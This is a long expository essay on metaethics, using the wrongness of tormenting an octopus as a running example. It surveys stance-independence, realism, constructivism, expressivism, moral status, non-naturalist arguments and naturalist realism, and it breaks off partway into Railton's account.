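# Are moral facts independent of human minds? Realism, constructivism, expressivism and the boundaries of moral status

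## What the dispute is about

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true, whereas normative ethics studies which moral judgements to accept. A normative ethicist might ask whether people may eat meat, while a metaethicist asks what kind of claim the sentence "eating meat is wrong" makes, whether anything could make it correct, and whether its correctness would depend on what people think. David Copp and Justin Morton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics*, trace the argument about dependence back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether things are pious because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are pious.

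Someone who says it is wrong to torment an octopus for fun, and wrong for the octopus's sake, makes two claims. The first is that tormenting the animal is wrong. The second is that the reason has to do with the octopus itself, not the feelings of onlookers or the habits the tormentor picks up. People who agree on both claims can still disagree about what makes them correct.

### Origin, meaning and truth

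Psychologists, anthropologists and biologists try to explain how people come to believe the octopus sentence. They might mention an inherited capacity for sympathy, or a childhood in which adults punished cruelty to pets. The person who holds the belief will rarely consider such an explanation complete. Nautilus' *Are We Cut Out for Universal Morality?* gives the example of somebody who thinks gender discrimination is wrong and hears that various causal factors fully explain the belief. That person will likely reply, "I believe it because it is wrong", and then give reasons.

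A separate question, about meaning, is what people are doing when they say "tormenting octopuses is wrong". According to cognitivism, moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, so the speaker is doing much the same as someone who says that octopuses have eight arms. Non-cognitivists deny this. Richard Joyce's *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites A. J. Ayer's 1936 proposal that "stealing money is wrong" works like "Stealing money!!" said in a disapproving tone. On Ayer's account, the octopus sentence would amount to "Tormenting octopuses!!" said in the same tone, which is neither true nor false.

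If the sentence does state something, we can still ask what would make it true, and knowing what the words mean may not answer that. People understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H2O, and they could not have learned this by reflecting on the word. Copp and Morton point out that, in the same way, the concept "bad" may differ from the concept "painful" even if badness and painfulness are the same property.

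The origin of a belief does not by itself settle whether the belief is true. A child believes that seven and five make twelve because a teacher drilled it into her, and she could learn it only because human beings inherit brains that can handle numbers. But the sum does not depend on teachers or brains, and a school that taught thirteen would be wrong. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *Moral Realism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised July 2026), reports that some philosophers make this point about evolution. They argue that natural selection presumably shaped our general cognitive dispositions, and that those dispositions still let us form justified beliefs about abstract mathematics and physics. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, grants that evolution has profoundly shaped our judgements about what we ought to do, but argues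 that, for the most part, nothing follows about what ultimately grounds such judgements.

The comparison with arithmetic shows that a belief can have causes of this kind and still be true, but not that moral beliefs are like arithmetical ones. Sayre-McCord (2013) describes the remaining worry in *Realism, Moral*. A full explanation of why someone believes a thing is made of wood will mention the wood, which gives the thing its look and feel. Critics say that a full explanation of why someone believes an act is wrong can mention the act's other features and the believer's background without mentioning wrongness. If they are right, the origins of moral beliefs could give us reason to doubt them, though this would not prove them false. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument.

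### Stance-independence

Joyce introduces the central distinction with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon, and it would still consist of carbon if everybody took it for something else. It might also be worth $1,000, but it would be worth more if everybody thought it was. The dispute over moral facts is, roughly, whether the wrongness of tormenting an octopus is independent of what people think, like the diamond's composition, or depends on it, like the diamond's price.

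A claim is stance-independent if it is true whatever anyone, actual or idealised, believes, feels or agrees to about the matter. The definition includes idealised people because philosophers who tie morality to attitudes seldom mean anyone's present opinions. They appeal to what people would accept if they had all the facts, reasoned consistently or bargained on fair terms. Such a truth could hold even if every living person denied it, but it would still depend on a stance. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, therefore counts as a stance any attitudinal state or activity, "whether actual or counterfactual". He roughly defines a fact as stance-independent if a full metaphysical account of it can leave stances out.

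The claim that some moral facts are stance-independent allows others to depend on attitudes. Copp and Morton borrow an example from Mark Schroeder, in which Ronnie has a reason to go to a dance because he loves dancing, while Bradley has a reason to stay away because he hates it. Everyone can accept this. The controversial view is that all reasons depend on attitudes in this way. According to the seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Sharon Street, a prominent critic of realism, likewise defines a realist as someone who holds that at least some truths about what we ought to do are independent of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, feelings of approval, and judgements about reasons.

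Small changes of wording can turn a mind-dependent account of goodness into a mind-independent one. Joyce's list includes these three accounts: a thing is good if and only if (1) Mary approves of it, (2) she would approve of it in certain circumstances, or (3) it merits her approval. The first two make goodness depend on Mary's actual or hypothetical approval. The third need not, because some standard might settle what merits approval whatever Mary or anyone else thinks. For this reason Copp and Morton do not count a view as mind-dependent when it relies on unexplained notions of appropriateness or ideal rationality.

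### Why "mind-independent" misleads

Many philosophers write "mind-independent", but "stance-independent" would be clearer because things can depend on minds in ways that are irrelevant to the dispute.

Cars depend on minds causally, since people had to design and build them, but a parked car stays where it is whatever anyone thinks about it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen makes the same point with fox terriers, which are as real as any other dog even though breeders intentionally shaped their features.

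Pain is a harder case because it is mental. If octopuses felt nothing, nobody could torment one, so the wrongness of tormenting an octopus depends on the octopus's mind. Utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right or wrong according to how much happiness and unhappiness they produce, makes every particular moral fact depend on mental facts, so no utilitarian could be a realist on a crude test of mind-independence. Sayre-McCord notes that such a test also threatens to rule out realism about psychology, which he calls "draconian".

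The realist Russ Shafer-Landau's remedy, which Copp and Morton develop, is to ask what makes the moral standard true rather than what it is about.

1. Tormenting the octopus causes it agony for the sake of fun.
2. Causing a creature agony for the sake of fun is wrong.
3. So tormenting the octopus is wrong.

Everyone can accept that premise 1 concerns a mental state. The metaethical dispute is about premise 2. If premise 2 is true only because people endorse it, or would endorse it after ideal reflection, then both it and the conclusion are stance-dependent. If it would be true whatever anyone endorsed, it is stance-independent, even though it is about pain. Likewise, "Pain is bad" can be about something mental and still be true whatever anyone thinks of it.

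Elizabeth Tropman proposed a different repair in 2018, which Joyce reports. On her definition, the fact that an act is wrong is objective if it does not depend *only* on some actual or hypothetical agent's attitude to the act, or on a belief that the act is wrong. Wrongness counts as objective under utilitarianism, since it also depends on how much happiness the alternatives would have produced. This result looks right, but for an incidental reason. A theory might say that an act is wrong exactly when its victim hates it. On Tropman's definition, wrongness would then not be objective, even if the theory's defender insists that the rule binds everyone regardless of what they think of the rule. On Shafer-Landau's test, the defender could still be a realist, which seems better.

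Rosen doubted that anyone could make the distinction precise, and wrote in 1994 that every attempt he knew of to find the principle behind our intuitions about objectivity fails. Copp and Morton think the test of principles solves the puzzle about utilitarianism, but they say the notion of mind-dependence needs more work.

### Five positions

The main positions differ in their answers to three yes-or-no questions. Do moral claims report facts? Are some of those claims true? Is their truth stance-independent?

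| Position | Report facts? | Some true? | Stance-independent? | What becomes of the octopus sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes | Yes | It is true whatever anyone thinks about tormenting octopuses |
| Constructivism | Yes | Yes | No | It is true if it follows from the standpoint of agents who value or reason under specified conditions |
| Relativism | Yes | Yes, relative to a framework | Usually no | It may be true relative to one culture's framework and false relative to another's |
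| Error theory | Yes | No | Does not arise | It tries to state a fact and fails |
| Expressivism | No | Not in the sense of matching a fact | Does not arise | It expresses an attitude or plan opposed to tormenting octopuses |

Among realists, naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about welfare or social cooperation, while non-naturalists hold that they are a distinct kind of fact that the sciences do not study.

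Some positions do not fit neatly into the table. Many expressivists are willing to call moral claims true because they accept minimalism, the view that calling a sentence true merely asserts it again. Relativism is also hard to place. Joyce describes someone who believes that different castes have different duties and that this is simply how the universe is. He uses the case to show that a relativist can regard moral facts as fully objective. Other relativists, as Sayre-McCord describes them, think the facts that ordinary moral talk requires do not exist, and they offer relative facts as a substitute.

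Philosophers also disagree about the word "realism". Sayre-McCord defines it by the first two questions alone, so a constructivist who answers yes to both can count as a realist. Joyce, following Rosen, calls that "minimal" realism and keeps "robust" realism for views that add objectivity. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, also reserves the label for views on which moral truths hold independently of attitudes, but he argues that an anti-realist can have a morality that is objective in another sense, because its judgements stay the same across standpoints. Here, "realism" means the stronger view, which answers yes to all three questions. Realists and constructivists plainly think they disagree about something, and the stronger sense makes it easier to see where they do.

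Realism in this sense does not guarantee moral knowledge. If the wrongness of tormenting an octopus is independent of human minds, as the carbon in a diamond is, everyone could be mistaken about it. The diamond's price is easier to find out because it depends on people. Joyce remarks that the wish for objective moral facts is in tension with the wish for guaranteed access to them, so someone drawn to realism by a hope for certainty may have chosen the wrong view.

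### Moral status and its grounds

The second half of the octopus sentence attributes moral status to the octopus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a being has this status exactly when it counts morally for its own sake, even if only a little. Others then have moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else.

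Immanuel Kant's view of animals shows what "for its own sake" excludes. Kant held that animals lack moral status but that we still have reason to avoid cruelty to them, since cruel habits might lead us to mistreat human beings. He could therefore agree that it is wrong to torment an octopus for fun, but he would deny that it is wrong for the octopus's own sake. On his account, it is wrong because the tormentor may go on to hurt people.

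Utilitarians who grant the octopus moral status think its interests must count in calculating which act is best. Non-utilitarians who grant it moral status think the octopus gives us reasons that come before any such calculation and may conflict with it, and that a person who ignores those reasons wrongs the octopus. Some also think that moral status comes in degrees, up to the "full" status that most people accord to human adults and infants. However, having a stronger reason to help one being than another does not prove that it has higher status. A person may lose far more by dying than a rabbit does, and this alone could give us a stronger reason to save the person even if the two had equal status.

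The grounds of moral status are the features that give a being that status. Sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, is one candidate, and rationality is another. The choice between them matters a good deal for human infants and octopuses. Philosophers have also asked about the status of embryos, people in a persistent vegetative state, trees, whole species and mountains. No proposed ground gives answers that everyone is comfortable with in all these cases.

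Anyone who bases moral status on sentience has to establish two claims about the octopus. The first is that it is sentient. This is a factual question for biologists and philosophers of mind. It may be hard to settle, but the answer does not depend on what we think about octopuses, and error theorists and expressivists can accept the answer as readily as realists can. The second claim is that sentience matters, meaning that a creature's capacity to suffer gives us reason, for its sake, not to make it suffer.

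Suppose a cook drops a live octopus into boiling water because she believes it has only reflexes and feels nothing. A customer who objects may share all her moral principles, and better evidence about octopus nervous systems might resolve their disagreement. A second cook accepts that the octopus is in agony but does not see why that should count against boiling it, and no further experiment on octopuses will settle whether it does. The metaethical dispute is about what, if anything, has gone wrong in the second cook's case. He might be missing a fact, violating a commitment that follows from his own values or reasoning, or taking a stand that other people oppose.

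## Non-naturalist realism: moral facts of their own kind

Non-naturalist realists think that the second cook, who does not see why the octopus's agony should count against boiling it, is missing a fact. He may know everything a biologist could tell him about agony and still miss this fact, because the sciences do not study it.

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, gave the view its best-known statement in 1903. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he held that moral judgements are true or false independently of our beliefs and attitudes, and that they cannot be reduced to or derived from judgements of another kind. He thought we know basic moral truths by intuition, meaning only that we do not infer them from other knowledge, and he did not think intuition infallible.

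The view then fell out of favor for about half a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* quotes Thomas Baldwin's summary of British ethics up to about 1960, according to which philosophers took Moore to have refuted naturalism, found his own alternative unacceptable, and gave up on objective moral facts. Russ Shafer-Landau, Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon, David Enoch and Terence Cuneo have since revived non-naturalism.

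Non-naturalists have no agreed definition of "non-natural". *The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2014) gives examples instead. It lists protons, being green and being in pain as things that most philosophers would call natural, and being morally wrong and being unreasonable as candidates for the non-natural. Since pain counts as natural, a non-naturalist can treat the octopus's suffering as an ordinary fact about an animal and hold that only its moral importance is non-natural.

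### The open question argument

Moore's main argument was directed at anyone who defines "good" in other terms, for instance as "pleasant".

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other expression, N.
2. Then anyone who grants that a thing is N but wonders whether it is good has failed to understand the words, like someone who wonders whether a bachelor is unmarried.
3. But whatever N is, people who understand the words perfectly well can wonder whether a thing that is N is good.
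4. So "good" does not mean N, and since this goes for every N, goodness is simple and indefinable.

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) applied the open question argument to the more sophisticated proposal that the good is what we desire to desire. When we ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, we are plainly not asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Bertrand Russell soon used the same argument against Moore's own definition of what we ought to do as what will produce the most good, and Moore gave up the definition.

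A naturalist who defines "good" as "pleasant" will reject step 3. A more careful version therefore starts from the weaker premise that the question *seems* open to competent speakers, and adds that the best explanation is that it is open. But it could also seem open because "good" has a hidden definition, just as speakers follow rules of grammar that they would not recognise if someone wrote them down. W. D. Ross replied that we eventually recognise a correct analysis as correct, whereas no amount of reflection makes "pleasure is good" look like a mere explanation of the word "good". Non-cognitivists instead explain the apparent openness by saying that calling something good expresses approval, and no description of a thing forces us to approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that non-cognitivists eventually benefited at least as much from Moore's argument as non-naturalists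 did.

Moore also failed to distinguish concepts from properties. Two different concepts can refer to the same property, as the concepts of water and H2O do. His argument makes a good case that moral concepts differ from natural ones, which few philosophers now dispute, but it does not show that moral facts differ from natural facts. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the argument's most influential defenders now also rely on the claim that naturalists have trouble explaining the part ethical concepts play when we decide what to do.

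### Compromise and standing firm

Enoch (2013) makes two main arguments in *Taking morality seriously*, and the first starts from a moral premise. In a 3:AM Magazine interview, *shameless realism goes robust*, he imagines two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla. Neither should insist on their own preference, and perhaps they should settle for strawberry.

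Suppose the same two people are about to cook an octopus. He wants to boil it alive, while she thinks this would be wrong and wants to kill it painlessly first. If she treated the disagreement like the one about ice cream, she would offer to toss a coin, or to boil every second octopus alive. Most people would think she is entitled to refuse to compromise. Enoch argues as follows.

1. When mere preferences clash, the people involved should look for an impartial solution.
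2. If moral judgements were only preferences, moral disagreements would be clashes of mere preferences.
3. So people who disagree about morality should look for an impartial solution.
4. But they may often stand their ground.
5. So moral judgements are not only preferences.

Factual disagreements look more like the octopus case. A hiker with good evidence that a bridge is unsafe should not toss a coin over whether to cross it. According to Manne and Sobel, Enoch accepts that we should sometimes compromise in factual disputes, especially with people whose beliefs are as well justified as ours, and claims only that in many circumstances impartiality applies to preferences and not to moral or factual disagreements.

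Hardly anyone believes that moral judgements are preferences like a taste for chocolate, so the argument also has to work against subtler views. A review of *Taking Morality Seriously* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions whether it does. An expressivist can say that disapproving of the boiling is proper because of facts that are not about our feelings, such as the animal's agony, and can stand firm on that basis.

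The octopus case also suggests another reply. A coin toss between the two cooks is hardly impartial, since the octopus has more at stake than either of them, and someone who bases morality on preferences could refuse the toss for that reason. Enoch could then ask why the octopus's preferences count, and whether the answer is itself only a preference. That is a fair question, but it is the original dispute between realists and their opponents. Even if Enoch's argument succeeds, it supports only the objectivity of morality, not non-naturalism, because a naturalist realist can stand firm too.

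### What deliberation needs

Enoch's second argument is meant to show that there are irreducible normative truths, meaning truths about what we ought to do or have reason to do. It answers Gilbert Harman's version of the worry that we can fully explain moral beliefs without mentioning wrongness. Harman contrasts moral beliefs with a physicist's belief that there is a proton in a cloud chamber, because the best explanation of her belief does mention the proton. So if we should believe only in what our best explanations require, we should not believe in non-natural moral facts.

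Enoch replies that we can no more give up deliberating than we can give up explaining things. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job to look after her father. She wants to know what she has most reason to do. She is not trying to predict what she will do, and she may not care which of her desires is stronger. Looking for an answer makes little sense unless there is one, so her deliberation requires normative truths. If we may believe in protons because explanation in physics requires them, Enoch sees no good reason to rule out believing in normative truths because deliberation requires them in much the same way.

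One worry is that needing a belief is not evidence for it. A lost sailor may need to believe in a rescue ship to keep going, but that does not make a ship more likely. Enoch can answer that explanation has the same problem, since it is also hard to say why the world should contain whatever would make it intelligible to us. A more serious difficulty is that the woman could deliberate just as well if her reasons were natural facts, or if they depended on what she would want after careful reflection. Enoch has to show that these alternatives would not give her what she is looking for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that much of the argument depends on this. The argument also concerns reasons in general and does not show that any of them are moral, though someone who already accepts non-natural reasons may find that accepting moral ones requires few further assumptions.

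### Moral truths built into moral concepts

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau look for moral claims that are true because of the concepts they contain. They call these claims "moral fixed points". Examples are that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. "Wrong" here means wrong unless something outweighs it. The claims apply only to beings like us in worlds like ours, so they need not hold in a world where, for example, people who are killed soon regenerate.

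Cuneo and Shafer-Landau list four signs of a conceptual truth:

- If it is true, it is necessarily true.
- It helps fix the subject matter, so that a code which permitted humiliating people for pleasure would not be a moral code at all.
- People who understand it find its denial bewildering.
- Understanding the concepts is enough to know it.

They think the fixed points show all four signs and take this as good evidence, though not proof, that they are conceptual truths. Such truths need not be obvious. For example, before 1963, philosophers did not generally realise that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

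Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that conceptual truths do not depend on human minds, because they regard concepts as abstract ways of thinking that exist whether or not anyone uses them. In their view, it belongs to the essence of the concept "wrong" that it applies to whatever the concept "recreational slaughter of a person" applies to. This is enough to make it true that such slaughter is wrong, so a philosopher could accept non-natural moral *truths* and still say that all moral properties are natural. On this account, people who deny every fixed point have a deficient grasp of moral concepts. They need not be confused, since they may have failed to acknowledge what the concepts imply because of a philosophical argument.

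In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) compare moral fixed points, such as the claim that recreational slaughter is wrong, to the claim that God rewards benevolence. A Christian might say that no faith without this belief would count as Christianity, but that would not make the belief true. At most, it would be a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Likewise, the concept of wrongness may guarantee only that *if* anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. Error theorists, who think that nothing is wrong, can accept this.

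Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that wrongness, unlike God, requires nothing of the world beyond the slaughter itself. In response, Evers and Streumer imagine an "anti-moralist" who has a different concept, "wrong-anti". He avoids acts that are wrong-anti and blames people who commit them, just as we do with wrong acts, but he takes it to be a conceptual truth that *stopping* recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If concepts are enough to make our moral claims true, they seem to be enough to make his claims true too. This is a powerful objection because realists want to say that he has got something wrong, which is hard to justify unless something besides the concepts favours ours.

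The fixed points may also be of limited help with octopuses. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's ten examples mention persons, innocent people, "others" and those in distress, but never animals. Someone could accept that it is wrong to torture others who have merely inconvenienced us and still ask whether an octopus is one of the "others".

### Explaining moral facts by essences

In *The Moral Universe* (2024), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau put more weight on essence, by which they mean what it is to be a given thing. Having three sides, for example, is part of the essence of a triangle. They argue that the moral status of certain kinds of act is likewise part of the essence of those acts. They formulate non-naturalism as the claim that we cannot fully state what some moral properties are without using normative terms.

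Cuneo uses the same idea to defend stance-independence. Suppose we ask why it is wrong to cause agony for fun, and keep asking until we reach a fundamental moral fact. A constructivist says the explanation ends with what agents endorse, or would endorse. Cuneo says it ends with an essence, much as the explanation of why triangles have three sides ends with what a triangle is. If that explanation is complete and doesn't involve attitudes, the fact is stance-independent. But a constructivist may reply that to be wrong just is to be ruled out from a certain standpoint, which would make attitudes part of the essence. Cuneo therefore needs some other reason to think that the essence of wrongness doesn't include attitudes.

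Bengson and colleagues also want to explain why moral reasons apply to people who do not care about morality. They start from things that have moral worth, such as someone's well-being, and argue that we can treat these things in ways that do or do not fit their worth. If an octopus's well-being has moral worth, the second cook has a strong reason not to boil the animal, whatever he wants.

### Do moral truths need a place in the world?

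Non-naturalists disagree about how much metaphysics their view needs. Parfit and Scanlon are "relaxed" realists. They think there are irreducible moral truths, but Parfit denies that these truths have "positive ontological implications". On this view, a complete inventory of the world could leave out wrongness, and it would still be true that tormenting octopuses is wrong. Similarly, we can be sure that seven and five make twelve without deciding whether numbers are part of the world. Moore may have had something similar in mind when he wrote that goodness, like a number, has "being" but does not "exist", although it is unclear what he meant.

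Enoch calls his position "robust" realism. He thinks moral properties belong in the inventory of what exists. Bengson and colleagues agree with him that the relaxed view is not enough. They object that relaxed realists cannot explain how moral facts are connected with the rest of the world, or why the fundamental moral principles hold.

Relaxed realists can't be accused of adding strange objects to the world, but the anti-moralist is a bigger problem for them than for robust realists. If claims about wrongness can be true without requiring anything of the world, claims about wrongness-anti seem able to be true in the same way. A robust realist can answer that some acts really have the property of being wrong, while nothing has the property of being wrong-anti.

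That answer may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Matti Eklund's argument that another community might use a word in making decisions exactly as we use "wrong", but refer to a different non-natural property. We would want to say that our property is the right one to care about, but "right" is our word, and they could say the same of their property using theirs. So even a robust realist has to explain how the practical role of our moral words ties them to one property and not another.

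### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be "queer", unlike anything else we know of. Recognising them would by itself motivate people to act, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. He concluded that there are none, though he thought ordinary moral talk presupposes them.

Many non-naturalists deny that moral facts have this power. A severely depressed person can sincerely judge that she ought to help a friend and feel no inclination to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism also mentions a parallel with pain. If a man said that an experience would be painful but had no wish to avoid it, we would doubt that he meant it or understood it, but nobody concludes from this that pain does not exist.

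A milder version of Mackie's point is harder to answer. Michael Smith holds that someone who judges that she is morally required to act will be motivated to do so unless she is irrational. If he is right, non-naturalists have to explain why it would be irrational to recognise a non-natural property and not be moved by it. Richard Chappell replies that decent people are moved by the octopus's pain, not by a non-natural property, which merely marks the pain as something it is correct to be moved by. Max Hayward finds this unsatisfactory because it seems to make the value of the things we love depend on whether non-natural properties exist. Hayward thinks a man's commitment to his partner should not depend on that.

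Non-naturalists do not need to posit a special faculty for knowing moral facts. Some think that we can see the wrongness when a bully beats a defenceless child, using only our usual senses and some moral sensitivity. Others think that we grasp basic moral principles by understanding them, as we do in logic. But the underlying problem remains. If non-natural properties cause nothing, they do not cause our intuitions, so it would be what Matt Bedke calls a "cosmic coincidence" if our intuitions matched them. Evolutionary objections raise a similar problem. The coincidence would be less puzzling if the fixed points were conceptual truths, because anyone who understood the concepts could then know them. The objection from Evers and Streumer is therefore more damaging than it first appears.

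### Supervenience

Imagine two kitchens that are alike down to the last atom and the last twinge of pain. In each of them a cook boils an octopus alive, with the same thoughts and the same intentions. It seems absurd to say that one cook acts wrongly and the other does not. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral *supervenes* on the natural: there can be no moral difference without a natural difference. For whole possible worlds, the claim is:

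For all worlds w₁ and w₂, if N(w₁) = N(w₂), then M(w₁) = M(w₂).

Here N(w) stands for all the natural facts in a world w, including facts about minds, and M(w) for all its moral facts. The dependence runs only one way, since two worlds might differ in the number of pebbles on a beach and be morally the same.

Almost everyone accepts supervenience, but it is awkward for non-naturalists. David Hume held that if two things are distinct, either could occur without the other. So if wrongness is something over and above the agony and the cook's intentions, there should be a possible world with the same agony and intentions but no wrongness, which supervenience rules out. Naturalists can easily explain why there is no such world. If wrongness is itself a natural property, worlds that share all their natural properties must share that one. McPherson argues in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics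 of Supervenience* that non-naturalists seem to be committed to a brute necessary connection, and that this counts against their view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be the best argument against non-naturalism, because it does not assume that science settles what exists. It relies on common sense, which non-naturalists tend to trust.

Some non-naturalists reply that the objection proves too much, since whether something is a chair also supervenes on microphysics, and nobody expects to define "chair" in terms of particles. Critics can answer that some kind of reduction is much more likely to succeed for chairs than for wrongness. Baldwin replies that supervenience is part of what moral words mean. This could explain why we would not call a property "wrongness" if it could vary on its own, but it does not explain how there could be a non-natural property that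 cannot vary on its own.

Shafer-Landau argued in 2003 that natural features fully constitute each instance of wrongness, even though wrongness in general is not a natural property. On this view, the wrongness of boiling this octopus consists in features such as its agony and the cook's indifference. But supervenience follows only if the same features must constitute wrongness wherever they occur, and that is what needed explaining.

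In *The Moral Universe*, he and his co-authors appeal to essences instead. They claim that part of what it is to be a moral property is that things have it fully in virtue of their non-normative properties. If one act is wrong fully in virtue of certain features, any other act with those features must also be wrong, so supervenience follows. They do not explain why moral properties have this essence, and they think no explanation is needed, just as none is needed for why triangles have three sides.

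A critic can press the point with one of Bengson and colleagues' own illustrations, which supposes that the essence of a morally required act is to maximise pleasure. The critic can ask why there could not be another property, exactly like being morally required, that acts have because they treat humanity as an end in itself. Bengson and colleagues would presumably reply that this is like asking for a property exactly like triangularity but without the three sides. But we can see what a triangle is, whereas people have argued for centuries about what makes acts morally required. The 2024 account explains supervenience, which Baldwin's reply could not do. However, it relies on essences that we cannot inspect as we can a triangle's, and anyone suspicious of brute necessary connections may be just as suspicious of these essences.

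### Mathematics and the norms of evidence

Non-naturalists often defend their view with a "companions in guilt" argument, which says that other respectable subjects face the same objections. Numbers do not seem to cause anything, and we have no sense organ for detecting them, yet we do not give up arithmetic. Scanlon models moral theory on mathematics and logic rather than science.

The comparison with mathematics shows that lacking causal powers is not a decisive objection to a kind of fact, but the comparison is imperfect. Physicists use mathematics constantly, which gives them a reason to accept mathematical facts that they do not have for moral facts. Mathematicians can usually settle their disagreements by proof. Arithmetic also contains no claims about what anyone should do, so Mackie's objection about motivation does not apply to it. Some philosophers, such as Hartry Field, have argued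 that numbers do not exist, so the objection about causal powers may count against mathematical facts too.

Norms of evidence are a closer match, because they also concern what people ought to do, or at least what they ought to believe. In *The normative web*, Cuneo (2007) argues that moral facts and facts about reasons for belief are so alike that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about reasons for belief either. He argues that there are facts about reasons for belief, and concludes that there are moral facts too. Denying that we ever have reasons for belief is awkward, since anyone who argues against moral realism presumably thinks the argument gives us a reason to reject it. Harman's own challenge relied on the notion of the *best* explanation, which is already evaluative.

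The weaker step is the claim that moral facts and facts about evidence are alike. Perhaps good evidence is whatever tends to lead to true beliefs, which looks like a natural fact, or perhaps the norms of evidence apply to us only because we want to know the truth. The second cook has no corresponding wish to spare the octopus, yet realists think it is wrong for him to boil it. Cuneo therefore has to show that people have reason to follow the evidence whatever they want. He has some support in the fact that a man who does not care whether the earth is round still seems to have good reason to believe that it is. The other response is to accept that if one kind of fact does not exist, neither does the other, and to reject both. Streumer has defended an error theory about all normative judgements, including those about evidence, and he argues that nobody, himself included, can believe it.

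## Naturalist realism: moral facts as facts about welfare and cooperation

Naturalist realists agree with Moore that boiling an octopus alive is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but they deny that its wrongness is a separate kind of fact from natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes natural facts as those we can learn about through scientific methods, and notes that philosophers disagree about which methods count as scientific. The view appeals to people who think both that everything is natural and that some things really are wrong. It could also remove the "cosmic coincidence" that troubles non-naturalists, because if moral facts have causes and effects, we can learn about them much as we learn about anything else.

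### One property, two concepts

In 1700, people who knew how to use the word "water" could have heard a description of H2O and wondered whether it described water. Their question was open by Moore's test, even though water was H2O. Sayre-McCord points out that people could likewise wonder whether the morning star was the evening star, though both names refer to the same planet.

Synthetic naturalists think goodness could be the same property as a natural one, such as promoting welfare, even though the two concepts differ. Because the concepts differ, someone who knows that a policy promotes welfare may still wonder whether it is good, so the open question argument does little to undermine this view. It is a stronger objection to analytic naturalism, which holds that moral words have the same meaning as some complicated natural description.

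The comparison with water shows only that such an identity is possible. Chemists had evidence about water, and naturalists need some reason to think that wrongness is natural too. Frank Jackson finds one in supervenience, the principle that there can be no moral difference without a natural difference:

1. List the complete natural features of every possible wrong act: N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on.
2. By supervenience, any act with one of these sets of features is wrong.
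3. So, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has N₁ or N₂ or N₃ and so on.
4. Properties that necessarily go together are the same property.
5. So wrongness is the property of having N₁ or N₂ or N₃ and so on.

Critics doubt step 4. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, but having three angles may not be the same property as having three sides. They also doubt that an endless list of alternatives amounts to a natural property. Even if the argument works, it does not explain what all the acts on the list have in common.

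Enoch's more basic objection is that natural and normative properties are "just too different" to be identical. Mark Schroeder replies that they would seem different even if they were identical, because no definitions connect our moral concepts with our natural ones. Enoch thinks non-naturalism better explains why there are no such definitions. The impression of difference does not settle much by itself, so we should also consider what naturalists think moral properties are.

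### Goods that sustain one another

Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) models goodness on health. Healthy people vary, and no single feature makes them healthy. But strength, energy and resistance to disease tend to occur together, because each helps maintain the others or the same bodily processes maintain them all. Health is this cluster of features together with the processes that sustain it. Doctors have to investigate which features belong in the cluster, and some patients will be neither clearly healthy nor clearly unhealthy.

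Boyd thinks human goods form a similar cluster. People need food and medical care, and probably also love, friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and some control over their own lives. In moderation, these goods support one another. For example, people who trust their friends find it easier to work together, and working together can leave them more time for friendship. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education also help these goods occur together. On his view, moral goodness is the whole cluster, including whatever sustains it, and an action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what sustains them.

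On this account, moral knowledge can grow through social experiments. Boyd suggests that nobody could have understood how democracy supports other human goods before the first limited democracies existed, and that only their example showed people how peculiar slavery was. He answers the objection that most people have held false religious theories of morality by pointing to biologists before Darwin, who credited God with the design of animals and still learned a great deal about anatomy.

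Boyd calls his account optimistic and offers it as a worked example, not as an established theory. It depends on the goods supporting one another. Suppose a society could provide friendship, art and leisure for most of its members indefinitely by exploiting a minority. Boyd could reply that exploitation would eventually undermine the mutual respect that the other goods depend on. He may be right, but most people would think the exploitation wrong even if it never had that effect.

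### What a fully informed self would want for you

*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) begins with what is good for a particular person. In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons faultlessly about how to achieve his ends.

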